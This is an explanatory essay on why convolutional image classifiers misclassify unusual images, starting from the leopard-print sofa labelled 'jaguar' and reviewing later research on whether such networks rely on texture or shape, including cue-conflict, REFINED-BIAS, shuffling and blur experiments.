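# Failures of convolutional image classifiers on unusual images: texture, missing parts and part-based recognition

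## The leopard-print sofa and the argument drawn from it

A convolutional network is an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "jaguar" or "school bus". It slides small learned filters over the picture and combines their responses layer by layer. These networks dominated the main public image-recognition contest from 2012, and by 2014 the best were nearly as accurate as a practised person on the contest's photographs. But they could still make errors that look absurd to people when given less familiar kinds of photographs.

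In a much-discussed case from *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, Khurshudov (2015) gave a convolutional network a photograph of a leopard-print sofa, and the network labelled it a big cat even though the photograph showed no head, tail, paws or eyes. He argued that the error came from the way these networks work, and that a good classifier would have to find an animal's parts before naming it.

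### The test

Khurshudov started from a published sample of results from AlexNet, the network that had made convolutional classifiers famous. AlexNet had labelled a leopard correctly and ranked jaguar and cheetah well below it. He wondered how it had told such similar animals apart. The jaguar is heavy and has a large jaw, the leopard is lighter, and the cheetah is slim, with two dark lines running down from its eyes. Their coats also differ. A jaguar has large rosettes (rings of black spots) with a small spot inside, a leopard has smaller rosettes, and a cheetah has plain scattered spots and no rosettes. A classifier could separate the three by coat alone, without learning anything about their bodies. So he looked for an object that had a leopard's coat pattern but not its body.

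He ran the photograph through CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet that comes ready-trained with Caffe, an open-source library for neural networks. The program printed "predicted class: 290", a position in a list of 1,000 classes counted from zero. *Caffe-Classification*, a tutorial that reprints the list, has leopard at 288, snow leopard at 289, jaguar at 290 and cheetah at 293, so the answer was jaguar. Readers of the technology forum Hacker News said in the discussion that followed, *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears* (2015), that the cover is a jaguar print. If they are right, the network correctly identified the pattern but misidentified the object.

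Khurshudov then presented the commercial service Clarifai, whose makers had done well in the same contest, as failing too. ImageIdentify, a new service from Stephen Wolfram's company, failed only on a copy of the picture rotated by 90 degrees. Khurshudov admitted that rotating it was cheating a little, but argued that such a simple change should not alter the answer so much. He also tried services from Microsoft and Google and reported that none of them handled the rotated sofa correctly.

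### How a convolutional network reaches an answer

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the contest used a subset with 1,000 classes. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained AlexNet on about 1.3 million of these images, roughly 1,300 per class. The network has about 60 million adjustable numbers. Training starts them at random values and repeatedly makes small changes that reduce errors on the training images.

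Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* offers a useful way to picture the result. An image is a list of pixel values, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each value. Training draws boundaries in that space that separate leopards from coffee cups. The boundaries also run through regions with no training images, and a picture from such a region still falls on one side or the other.

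In Caffe's description of CaffeNet, the input is 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, and the first layer has 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels. A filter is a small grid of weights. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products, so the response is high where the image resembles the filter's pattern. The network applies the same filter at every position, so a black spot produces the same response in the top left corner as at the bottom right.

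After some of these layers, the network pools the responses, keeping only the highest in each small block of neighbouring responses and discarding its position within the block. This makes the later layers less sensitive to small shifts. Four further layers of filters then work on the responses of earlier layers and can combine edges into corners, spots or larger patterns.

The receptive field of a unit is the patch of the image that can influence it, and it grows with depth. In CaffeNet it measures 11 by 11 pixels in the first layer, 51 by 51 in the second and 163 by 163 in the fifth. One reader on Hacker News guessed that the filters were large enough to cover a whole spot but too small to cover a whole cat. That is right for the first layer, but a unit in the fifth can depend on about half the area of the picture, which is enough to include much of a cat. The architecture does not determine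 whether such a unit uses the whole patch.

Pooling does not remove all information about position either. After the last pooling layer, CaffeNet still has a six-by-six grid of cells with 256 responses each, or 9,216 numbers in total. The next layer has a separate weight for each number, so it can learn to treat a face-like response at the top of the picture differently from the same response at the bottom.

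The final layer produces one score for each of the 1,000 classes. A function known as the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all 1,000 results:

probability of a class = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all classes

The probabilities add up to 1, and the highest one is the classifier's confidence. They depend only on the differences between scores. If one score is 10 points above each of the other 999, its class receives about 96 percent, whether the scores are 20 and 10 or minus 50 and minus 60. A picture that matches every class badly can therefore produce the same confidence as one that matches a single class well.

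The program also prints an answer even when confidence is low. For a photograph of a cat, Caffe's example gives tabby 31 percent, tiger cat 24, Egyptian cat 12, red fox 10 and lynx 7, and reports "281", the number for tabby. The code in the sofa post also prints only the number of the top class, so "290", the number for jaguar, doesn't show whether CaffeNet gave jaguar 90 percent or 20.

### How much one picture can prove

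The code in the original post follows Caffe's example almost line for line, with two differences that bear on the result.

One problem is a missing setting, raw_scale=255. Caffe's *io.py*, the file that prepares pictures for the network, loads every colour value as a number between 0 and 1. CaffeNet needs values between 0 and 255, so the setting must be 255 for this network, as noted in the file. The program then subtracts the average colour of the ImageNet photographs, which is about 104 for blue, 117 for green and 123 for red. With the setting, a picture's blue values can range from minus 104 to plus 151. Without it, they all lie between minus 104 and minus 103. The network therefore receives a nearly black rectangle with 1/255 of the proper contrast, and any other photograph would give it nearly the same input.

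If the printed code is exactly the code that ran, the answer 290 is hardly evidence about spots. But that seems unlikely, because the network would have had to pick one of the few spotted cats among 1,000 classes by luck when given a near-black input. More likely, the setting was lost when Khurshudov prepared the post, or his copy of the library handled scaling differently. Running the code with and without the setting would settle the question.

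The other difference is image size. By default, the program cuts ten pieces from each photograph, each 227 pixels square to match the network's input, and averages the ten predictions. The pieces are the four corners, the centre and a mirror image of each. Caffe's example first shrinks the photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, so each piece covers 79 percent of it. The sofa code uses 500 by 500, so each piece covers only 21 percent. If the sofa filled most of the frame, no piece contained all of it. With those settings, CaffeNet was classifying patches of upholstery, and even a network that had learned outlines perfectly would not have seen a complete one.

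Readers who repeated the test got results that fit this suspicion. One ran the upright picture through a public demo built on the same library and got "studio couch, day bed" at 97 percent, according to Hacker News. (This is the closest of the 1,000 classes to "sofa", which is not among them.) The demo may have used a different network or different settings, so this result doesn't strictly contradict the original one. Others tried the upright picture in ImageIdentify, which returned "settee", a small sofa. Another service returned "brown leopard print couch".

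ImageIdentify misidentified the leopard-print sofa only when it was rotated, and the rotation alone may have been enough to cause the error. A reader who tried ordinary sofas photographed from above got answers such as "nail" and "light bulb". Someone writing as a member of the ImageIdentify team replied that they had not trained it for large rotations, and that showing it couches at all angles would be easy.

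Later work confirms that turning an object seriously disrupts recognition by itself. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, rendered 51 everyday objects with their normal surfaces and no background, both upright and in odd orientations. They tested five leading image networks, some convolutional and some not, on choosing between two labels for each image. The networks averaged 99.6 percent on the upright objects and 67.1 percent on the turned ones, where guessing would give 50. Earlier work that they cite found that networks did worst when an object was 90 degrees from its usual position, the angle Khurshudov chose. It also found that networks trained on turned pictures cope well with turns in the plane of the picture but still do badly when the object rotates in depth.

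The sofa example shows that a respected network could label a sofa as a jaguar, at least when the image was prepared in a certain way. It cannot show how often this happens or that the leopard print caused the error. To test the cause, one would want images of the same sofa in a plain cover, the same fabric lying flat, and a jaguar with its coat painted over, all prepared in the same way.

An out-of-distribution image is unlike those the classifier was trained on, but nobody has altered it to cause an error. The upright sofa is an example, since someone chose the fabric to please a buyer. An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed on purpose, usually very slightly, to make the classifier get it wrong. The turned copy falls between the two, because Khurshudov turned it to test the service, but the change is large and obvious.

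Ollikka and colleagues faced a similar question because they had deliberately picked many poses on which one network, EfficientNet, failed. They argued that this was "hardly adversarial", since EfficientNet also failed on 14.5 percent of random poses, which is often enough for failures to turn up without a deliberate search.

### The argument

Khurshudov took the sofa as a symptom, and his reasoning does not depend entirely on that one photograph. It comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

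1. The network tells spotted cats by their coat.
2. Convolution and pooling ignore how the parts of an object are arranged.
3. The classifier must pick a class, however poor the match.
4. More data cannot cure this, because unseen combinations of object and pattern never run out.

Therefore a good classifier must find parts such as paws, face and tail, and understand how they fit together.

Khurshudov supports the claim about coats with what he calls a guess. Leopard-print sofas are rare, rosettes are otherwise found only on big cats, and the pattern distinguishes the cats from each other more simply than jaw size does. As a rough illustration, suppose that one of 1,300 couch photographs has a leopard print and that there are about 3,900 photographs of leopards, jaguars and cheetahs. The pattern on its own then favours a cat by 3,900 to 1. But the outline is also evidence. If a sofa-shaped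 outline were 100,000 times as common among couches as among big cats, a classifier that weighed both cues properly would favour the couch by about 26 to 1.

So the rarity of such sofas doesn't make the error inevitable, because the network must also give the outline too little weight. A plausible reason it might do so is that leopards and jaguars have much the same outline, which therefore does little to help the network tell them apart. This was conjecture in 2015. Researchers later tested it directly with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

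A leopard's outline changes when it crouches, stretches or turns its back, but its spots stay. A network can therefore handle all these poses with a simple rule that counts spot-like responses across the whole picture, regardless of their arrangement. Khurshudov went further and said that a convolutional network cannot tell a cat on the floor from a cat upside down on the ceiling. He cited a 2011 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues that proposed replacing such networks with "capsules", groups of units that also record the pose of a part.

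His own test counts against the strong version of this claim. ImageIdentify named the sofa correctly when it was upright and wrongly when it was on its side, so it was not indifferent to orientation. The test leaves open a weaker claim, that a network may be sensitive to the orientation of the whole picture but largely insensitive to whether the parts within it are in their proper places.

It is true that a classifier with a softmax over a fixed list must pick a class. Khurshudov contrasts this with the way people treat digits: two small circles, one above the other, make an eight, and a shape with none of the elements of any digit is not a digit. But the forced choice doesn't favour part-based recognition in particular, because an otherwise unchanged network could be allowed to abstain, or decline to answer, when its evidence is weak. Abstention also wouldn't have been the ideal response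 to the sofa, since CaffeNet's list included a correct answer, "studio couch".

Khurshudov concedes that a network trained on enough leopard-print sofas would classify them correctly, but he argues that there will always be another object in another pattern. Whether this is a problem depends on what the network learns from the added images. If it learns one exception at a time, he is right and the list of exceptions has no end. But if training on many kinds of object with mismatched prints teaches it to treat prints as weak evidence in general, it will not need examples of every combination.

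The conclusion doesn't follow even if all four premises are true. The program that finds paws and faces has to learn what they look like, normally through the same kind of training on photographs. If training on whole animals leads a network to rely on spotted fur, training on labelled paws might do so too, and the program would then report paws on the sofa. The proposal therefore works only if other objects are harder to mistake for the parts than for the whole animal.

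A commenter on Hacker News suggested that the missing step might be a second look at the picture. After tentatively labelling it "leopard", the system would look for a head, legs and a tail, and drop the label if it found none. This is more demanding than detecting parts to arrive at a label, because the system must also treat the absence of a part as evidence.

### Two early replies

The most informed commenter on Hacker News was not surprised. The commenter called convolutional networks "very good single glance texture recognizers" and compared them to a person who sees a picture for a split second and might also report a leopard. The commenter blamed the data as well as the design, and suggested adding leopard-textured objects of many classes to the training set.

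The commenter was almost certainly Andrej Karpathy, then a computer-vision researcher at Stanford. The commenter claims to have been the human labeller in a comparison of people and networks on ImageNet, with an error of about 5 percent, and Karpathy (2014) had described that exercise in *What I learned competing against a convnet*. Karpathy gives error rates of 5.1 percent for the best human annotators and 6.7 percent for GoogLeNet, the strongest network of the time, on the page he built for the exercise. An error here means that the right class was not among five guesses. Both figures come from the contest's own photographs, so neither measures performance on leopard-print sofas.

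Another reader objected that people are extremely good at spotting faces and legs and would not see a leopard, however short the glance. Ollikka and colleagues later ran a related experiment, using rotated objects rather than misleading fabrics. Twelve people each saw a third of the pictures for 40 milliseconds per picture, followed by flickering noise to cut off further processing. Nobody saw the same object in two poses. Accuracy was 90.2 percent on upright objects and 69.8 percent on rotated ones, close to the networks' 67.1 percent. Another twelve people reached 88.4 percent on the rotated objects at 150 milliseconds, and people with unlimited time reached 98.9 percent.

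These results favour Karpathy's comparison so far, but people and networks made different mistakes. Ollikka and colleagues split the turned pictures into those that EfficientNet had got right and those it had got wrong. The five other networks scored 80.0 percent on the pictures it had got right and 54.2 percent on the rest, while people's scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. All the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, presumably because of its thin legs, but most people who saw it for 40 milliseconds did not. The researchers think that hurried people keep the overall structure and lose the detail, and that networks tend to do the reverse. If that carries over to printed fabric, a person who glanced at the sofa would be more likely to report a piece of furniture than a leopard. The researchers note that separating the effects of texture and structure would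 take an experiment that varies one without the other.

A second reply comes from an online discussion of AI risk, where one participant had cited the sofa as a case where a classifier that seems to work well breaks down. Another answered that the network had done what its designers trained it to do, which was to perform well over the whole training set with little computation per picture, so it hadn't broken down. The contest also penalised all mistakes equally, so confusing a dog with a cat counted no more than confusing two similar breeds of dog. People who do better on the sofa use more time and far more neurons, this participant argued, so the fair comparison is with a person who only glances at the picture. The first participant was not persuaded, saying that the answer is obvious to any human and that speed is a poor excuse for missing it. Someone else added that a leopard-print sofa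 isn't an edge case for people.

Neither side disputed what the network had done, but one judged it by the task its designers had set and the other by what a user would expect from the word "recognition". A single rare sofa hardly matters for the designers' task, but it matters a good deal to a user, who will assume from the label "jaguar" that there is an animal in the picture.

### Two kinds of error

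In the sofa example, the classifier reports a cat where there are no cat parts. The opposite error is to miss a real cat because its parts are hidden behind a branch or outside the frame. Khurshudov's remedy addresses the first error but introduces the second because, as he observes, some leopard photographs show a face and all four paws, while others show only a back and a curled tail.

When only a leopard's back and tail are visible, counting spots works very well. A rule that requires a face would stop the program from labelling the sofa a jaguar, but it would also miss that leopard. A looser rule that requires any two parts would keep the leopard if the program recognises a back as a part, but the program may then count a padded armrest as a part too. Success on sofas alone is therefore weak evidence of better recognition. A classifier that never answered "cat" would pass every such test,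 so the evaluation must also count the real cats it misses at the same settings.

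## Whether convolutional networks classify by texture

The first premise of the sofa argument, which Khurshudov offered as a guess, is that the network recognizes spotted cats by their coat. Since 2018, researchers have tested the broader claim that convolutional networks rely more on texture than on shape. They have shown networks images in which texture and shape suggest different classes, images with only one of the two, and photographs with most of one removed. The results conflict, partly because the experiments measure different things and partly because researchers distinguish texture from shape in different ways.

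### What a rosette is

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines texture as an image region with spatially stationary statistics. This means that measurements such as the average colour, the contrast or the share of edges at each angle are about the same wherever in the region they are taken. Fur, gravel and printed fabric fit this definition. The paper defines shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including both the outline and inner lines such as the edge of a jaw against a neck.

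On this definition, a single rosette is a local shape rather than a texture, because its rim and centre differ. A flank with fifty rosettes is a texture, because one stretch of it looks much like the next. Geirhos and colleagues similarly say that one bottle has a shape, but a picture crammed with bottles works as a texture.

Later researchers draw the boundary between texture and shape differently. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, call a pattern a texture if it repeats within patches of several sizes, and they list the cheetah among the animals and objects that people recognise by texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, count repetitive patterns and fine surface detail as texture, but count the contours of small parts as shape. A rosette fits their descriptions of both texture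 and shape, so an experiment can find that a network depends on "local shape" when the network is responding to spots.

### Images in which shape and texture disagree

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 pictures of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bear, car, chair and keyboard. They added 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For animals, these were typically patches of skin or fur. Clocks and bottles have no distinctive surface, so the researchers used pictures of many clocks or many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four tested networks classified correctly. Otherwise, a network might fail to classify an image by its texture only because it couldn't recognise that texture.

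They then merged an object picture with a texture picture by style transfer, which adjusts the pixels of an image until a convolutional network's responses to it meet two conditions. The deeper filters must respond at each position much as they do to the object picture, which preserves the layout. Pairs of filters must also respond together as strongly, on average over the whole image, as they do to the texture picture, which reproduces the surface pattern regardless of where it appeared. They made five images for each of the 256 combinations of 16 shapes and 16 textures, 1,280 in total. The analysis excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture, leaving 1,200.

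Ten people saw all the images. In each trial, a small square appeared for 300 milliseconds to fix their gaze, followed by the image and then 200 milliseconds of noise. They then had 1,500 milliseconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were told to pick the category they saw and that there was no right or wrong answer. The paper's main text gives the image's viewing time as 300 milliseconds, but an appendix gives 200. Only the shorter time fits the appendix's total of 2,200 milliseconds per trial.

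The score, shape bias, is a simple ratio:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that match neither category drop out.

| | Shape (%) | Texture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015, has since become the standard network for tests in this field. It gave an image of a cat with elephant skin a 64 percent probability of being an Indian elephant and divided nearly all the rest between a lemur and a black swan. A deeper relative trained on a different photograph collection, Open Images, showed a similar preference, so the result is not limited to ImageNet. The architecture does not force this preference either, since a ResNet-50 retrained on photographs repainted in random artistic styles scored 81 percent.

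AlexNet, the close relative of the network in the sofa test, has the weakest texture preference of the four, but its figure is uncertain. Kim and colleagues ran AlexNet on the same images and got 26 percent, while their figure for ResNet-50 was again 22 percent. The two teams may have used differently trained copies of AlexNet.

The human result is relevant to Karpathy's comparison of these networks to a person at a single glance. People in this experiment saw each image for a fifth of a second, or at most a third, and still answered by shape almost every time. Another ten people, told to ignore the shape and click on the texture, still gave the shape in many trials. A glance of this length is therefore enough for a person to see a sofa as a sofa. It is a long glance, though, compared with those in Ollikka and colleagues' experiment with rotated objects, where people did as badly as the networks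 only at 40 milliseconds. The conflict experiment has no condition that short.

The icons may also have nudged people toward choosing by shape. They showed each category as a silhouette, so someone who was unsure could match the remembered outline to one on the screen. Burgert and colleagues raise this objection and replaced the icons with written names in their own experiment.

### What the score hides

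Kim and colleagues use an example to show that shape bias does not measure how well a network recognises either shape or texture. Suppose that one network names the shape in 8 of 100 conflict images and the texture in 2, and gets the other 90 wrong. Its shape bias is 8 ÷ (8 + 2), or 80 percent. A network that names the shape in 80 images and the texture in 20 has the same shape bias, although it names the shape ten times as often.

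A network's shape bias score can rise while its recognition of shapes gets worse. If a network goes from 20 shape answers and 60 texture answers to 10 of each, its shape bias doubles from 25 to 50 percent, even though it recognises half as many shapes. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) also criticise the score in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. Across 86 networks, they found only a moderate correlation, 0.64, between shape bias and performance on a direct test of whether a network is sensitive to how parts are arranged.

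The finding about ResNet-50 still holds despite this objection, because the model's low ratio means that texture answers outnumbered shape answers by more than three to one. But the objection does undermine the score as a measure of progress, which is how many later papers have used it.

### Are the images a fair contest?

Style transfer separates shape from texture using a network's responses, and the result need not match what people mean by those words. Kim and colleagues checked this by comparing which categories networks recognised well in different kinds of picture. Success on the "shape" half of conflict images went mainly with success on edge drawings, which carry local contours, rather than with success on plain silhouettes, as would be expected if that half carried the whole form. Success on the "texture" half partly tracked success on the shape pictures, which suggests that it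 also contained some shape. A texture made of many clocks, for example, still shows dials and hands. Burgert and colleagues show a boat with "chair texture" that has the same problem. Some answers counted as texture may therefore be based on local shape.

The two cues also differ in strength. In one image, elephant-skin texture makes a keyboard's shape unrecognisable, and in another, clocks hide a bear. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both halves of such images, people got 78 percent of the shapes but only 42 percent of the textures. The human score of 95.9 percent therefore partly reflects textures that people could not name. For the networks, texture is the stronger cue, because style transfer spreads it over the white background as well as the object. A network that adds up evidence from every position receives evidence of elephant skin from the whole image, but evidence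 of a cat from only one outline.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, measured how much the background affects a network's bias toward texture. They took the original conflict images and faded the texture outside the object to white in steps. They also borrowed a procedure from research on how children learn words. In each trial, the network processes a reference image, a second image with the same shape and a third with the same texture. The researchers record which of the two matches produces responses in the network's next-to-last layer that are more similar to those for the reference. For a standard ResNet-50, the shape match was more similar in 2 percent of trials with the full background and in slightly more than half with a white background. The original scoring method gave a very similar pattern.

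These results call for caution because an untrained ResNet-50 with random weights also strongly favored shape. The matching shape was in exactly the same position in these trials, so overlapping pixels alone could produce a match. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the objects in random positions. The networks' results varied more, but all of them still matched by shape more often than chance.

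In an ordinary photograph of a sofa with a printed cover, the pattern stops at the sofa's edge, so the photograph resembles the white-background images more than the original ones. ResNet-50 classified the white-background images by shape about as often as by texture. But the published sofa code cut the photograph into small pieces, and fabric may have filled many of them, in which case the network would be much more likely to classify them by texture.

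The kind of object that carries the pattern also seems to matter. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled each of 40 silhouettes with the surface of another object and gave them to VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16. Twenty were artefacts, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball or an aeroplane covered in otter fur. The network gave the shape's label a higher probability than the texture's for 14 of these. The other 20 were animals, such as a camel in zebra stripes, and the shape's label had the higher probability for only 3 of them.

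The animal result fits Khurshudov's idea that a network gains little from learning the outlines of cats with similar bodies. The artefact result is harder for him to explain. A sofa is an artefact, so a network that follows the shape of most artefacts should get most patterned sofas right, as the public demo did with the leopard-print one. Both results are weak evidence, however, because across 40 cut-outs the network's first answer matched the shape five times, the texture four times, and usually neither.

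The remaining objection is to the restricted list of answers. Geirhos and colleagues converted the networks' 1,000 classes into 16 categories and ignored classes that belonged to none of them. If a network ranks rabbit first, cat second and dog third, and rabbit is not among the 16, the procedure records "cat". Kim and colleagues found that this inflates the scores for both shape and texture. The convolutional networks they tested averaged 20 percent correct for shape and 30 percent for texture with the restricted list, but 4 and 21 percent with the full list. The restriction raises the shape score more, so removing it makes the preference for texture look stronger, although for ResNet-50 the change is small, from 22 percent shape to 18 or 19 percent.

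### One cue at a time

Kim and colleagues replaced the conflict images with REFINED-BIAS, a benchmark of 6,000 pictures that each show only shape or only texture. Ten of its 20 categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, clock and iPod, and the other ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry, brain coral, dishcloth and cheetah. For shape pictures, a program finds the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For texture pictures, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them so that no outline remains. People named 99 percent of the shapes and 87 percent of the textures, a much smaller gap than with the conflict images.

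The new score uses the network's full ranking of 1,000 classes. A picture scores 1 if the network ranks the right class first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. The network's sensitivity to a cue is the average score over all the pictures for that cue. Dividing shape sensitivity by the sum of the shape and texture sensitivities gives a preference that can be compared with the old shape bias.

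ResNet-50 scores 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, a shape preference of almost exactly 50 percent, compared with 22 percent on the conflict images. AlexNet scores higher for texture (0.56) than for shape (0.36), and so does VGG-16 (0.67 and 0.55). ResNet-152, a much deeper network, scores higher for shape (0.64) than for texture (0.52). Convolutional networks with larger receptive fields tended to be more sensitive to shape. That makes sense, since a unit can only respond to a large form if it receives input from all of it.

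Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny deliberate changes to an image, can also produce a false gain of the kind described above. The most strongly trained version of ResNet-50 in the comparison has a shape bias of 74 percent on the conflict images, up from 22 percent. But the separate scores show that it became less sensitive to both shape (from 0.56 to 0.43) and texture (from 0.57 to 0.50).

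REFINED-BIAS takes its shape score from hourglasses and clocks and its texture score from strawberries and cheetahs, so it never sets the two cues against each other in one picture. An even score therefore does not mean that a network would be equally likely to classify the sofa by shape or by texture. The researchers also picked categories in which one cue is decisive, so the result shows what networks can do with favourable images. When they tried less distinctive categories, most of the differences between training methods disappeared.

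The case for the benchmark's accuracy is somewhat circular too. Kim and colleagues see a sign of validity in the fact that training methods meant to promote shape raise the preference for shape on their pictures, while adversarial training does not. This assumes that these methods work as intended, which is one of the things such a benchmark is supposed to test.

### Preference and reliance

A network's preference is the cue that determines its answer when two cues point to different classes. Its reliance on a cue is how much its accuracy depends on that cue in ordinary photographs, where all the cues agree. A network can prefer a cue without relying on it. For example, a network that uses both outline and coat might classify every normal leopard correctly with either one missing. It relies on neither, but when it classifies a leopard-print sofa, the stronger cue in that picture will determine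 its answer. Burgert and colleagues note that a cue may win such a conflict because it is conspicuous, even if another cue normally predicts the class better.

Khurshudov's argument depends on both reliance and preference. His premise about coats concerns reliance, and only for a few of the 1,000 classes, while the error on the sofa concerns preference. Conflict images can therefore make the error less surprising, but they don't establish his explanation for it.

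### Taking one cue away

Burgert and colleagues measured how much each network relied on a cue by weakening one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and recording how much accuracy the network kept. They used 800 photographs, 50 for each of the same 16 categories. A ResNet-50 had classified nearly all of them with high confidence.

The researchers disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the squares, which were about 75 pixels wide. They disrupted local shape the same way, using a six-by-six grid with squares about 37 pixels wide. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar colour, smoothing surfaces but preserving strong edges. They removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, seeing each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by noise. Each person saw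 only one version of any picture and could answer "not clear".

The table gives the accuracy that remained, as a percentage of accuracy on the untouched photographs.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
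| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| MobileNetV3 | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Disrupting global shape reduced the basic ResNet-50's performance about as much as removing texture did, and disrupting local shape reduced it far more. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that this may have looked like reliance on texture in the conflict experiment.

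With modern training, the same architecture kept more than twice as much of its performance under fine shuffling. ConvNeXtV2, a recent convolutional network, did slightly better. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 did not show this improvement, although they were also trained with elaborate recipes. The vision transformer ViT, which divides the picture into patches and can relate distant patches to each other from the first layer, did no better than the best convolutional networks. CLIP's image network, which learned from 400 million captioned images, came closest to human performance.

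The features a convolutional network relies on also depend on the subject matter of its training images, so convolution alone does not determine them. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on aerial and satellite images, it depended much more on texture, presumably because fields and housing estates have no characteristic outline. On medical images, it tended to depend more on colour.

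There are good reasons to distrust the 28 percent figure as a measure of local shape, though. One is that it depends somewhat on the scoring rule. A prediction counted as correct only if the right category received more than half of the total probability. If the right category only needs to have the highest probability, the figure rises to 36 percent.

Shuffling also creates a grid of false edges across the picture. To measure their effect, the researchers laid the edges from a shuffled picture over the unshuffled one. With an eight-by-eight grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54 percent with the false edges alone and 7 percent with real shuffling. Moving the squares clearly lowers the score further, but the false edges account for a substantial part of the drop.

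The most serious difficulty is that the operations differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, the bilateral filter leaves about 52 percent of a picture's texture, while fine shuffling leaves about 18 percent of its shape. A network that depended equally on both cues would still lose more from the shuffling because it removes more.

Neither shuffling nor bilateral filtering does much to test whether a network recognises leopards by their spots. Shuffling 37-pixel squares leaves most of the rosettes on a distant leopard whole, because each is only a dozen pixels across. The bilateral filter probably preserves many of them too, because a black mark on tan fur has a strong edge.

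The class-by-class results for the basic ResNet-50 suggest that patterned animals may differ from the average. Fine shuffling hurt performance more than smoothing did in 88 percent of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. But Burgert and colleagues list the zebra, along with corn, the spider's web and the stone wall, among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape. When a picture of a zebra is cut into squares and shuffled, the stripes are still visible within the squares. It is a natural guess that the same holds for spotted cats, but leopards and jaguars are not among the published examples.

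### Matching the damage

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to correct the difference in strength. They argue that the percentage of texture removed is not directly comparable to the percentage of shape removed. Moving a whole picture five pixels sideways greatly lowers its shape score, because the edges no longer line up with the originals, yet the objects are as recognisable as before. They therefore built an index of how much an operation blurs the distinctions between categories, and compared operations with the same index value.

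The calculation uses the same kind of 800-photograph collection and does not involve the networks under test:

1. A program shrinks each picture to 128 by 128 pixels and divides it into regions, using the whole picture, its quarters and its sixteenths, 21 regions in all. In each region it measures coarse and fine detail in several directions with wavelets, which are small wave-like patterns of different sizes.
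2. Two standard statistical methods reduce this long list of numbers. The first, principal component analysis, keeps up to 512 combinations of measurements that vary most. The second, linear discriminant analysis, finds at most 15 directions that best separate the 16 categories. The researchers fit both to the untouched pictures only.
3. Each picture is now a point in this space. Let B be the spread between categories: for each category, the squared distance from its average point to the overall average, multiplied by its number of pictures, summed over categories. Let W be the spread within categories, the sum of squared distances from each picture to its own category's average. Separability is J = B ÷ W.
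4. The altered pictures go through exactly the same steps, with nothing refitted, and yield their own J.

The Semantic Degradation Index is then

index = 1 − (J of the altered pictures ÷ J of the untouched pictures)

For example, if J is 4 for the original images and 1 after blurring, the index is 0.75. An index of 0 means the categories are as distinct after blurring as before.

To suppress texture, Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur, which softens everything in the image. To disrupt shape, they replaced shuffling with smooth warping, which creates no false edges. They applied both at many strengths, plotted the accuracy each network kept against the index, and compared the two curves where they overlapped. At similar index values, all five convolutional networks (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV4) kept less accuracy under blur than under warping. The researchers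 conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

The matching may not have produced the reversal. Jiang and colleagues also report results for one unmatched setting of each operation, and four of the five networks already did worse under blur than under warping. ResNet-50 kept 64 percent of its accuracy under blur and 72 percent under warping. Only EfficientNet did better under blur, keeping 75 percent compared with 73 percent under warping. The change of operations may therefore explain most of the reversal. A ConvNeXt network kept 91 percent of its accuracy under the bilateral filter in the earlier experiment but 64 percent under Gaussian blur in this one, although both operations are supposed to remove texture.

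Blur is also a poor way to remove texture alone. In the representative setting, it reduced the two texture measures to 39 and 30 percent of their original values, but it also reduced the two shape measures to 79 and 57 percent. Warping was more selective and left both texture measures above 80 percent. Two operations with equal index values do a similar amount of damage, but the kind of damage can differ, and part of what the networks lost under blur was contour.

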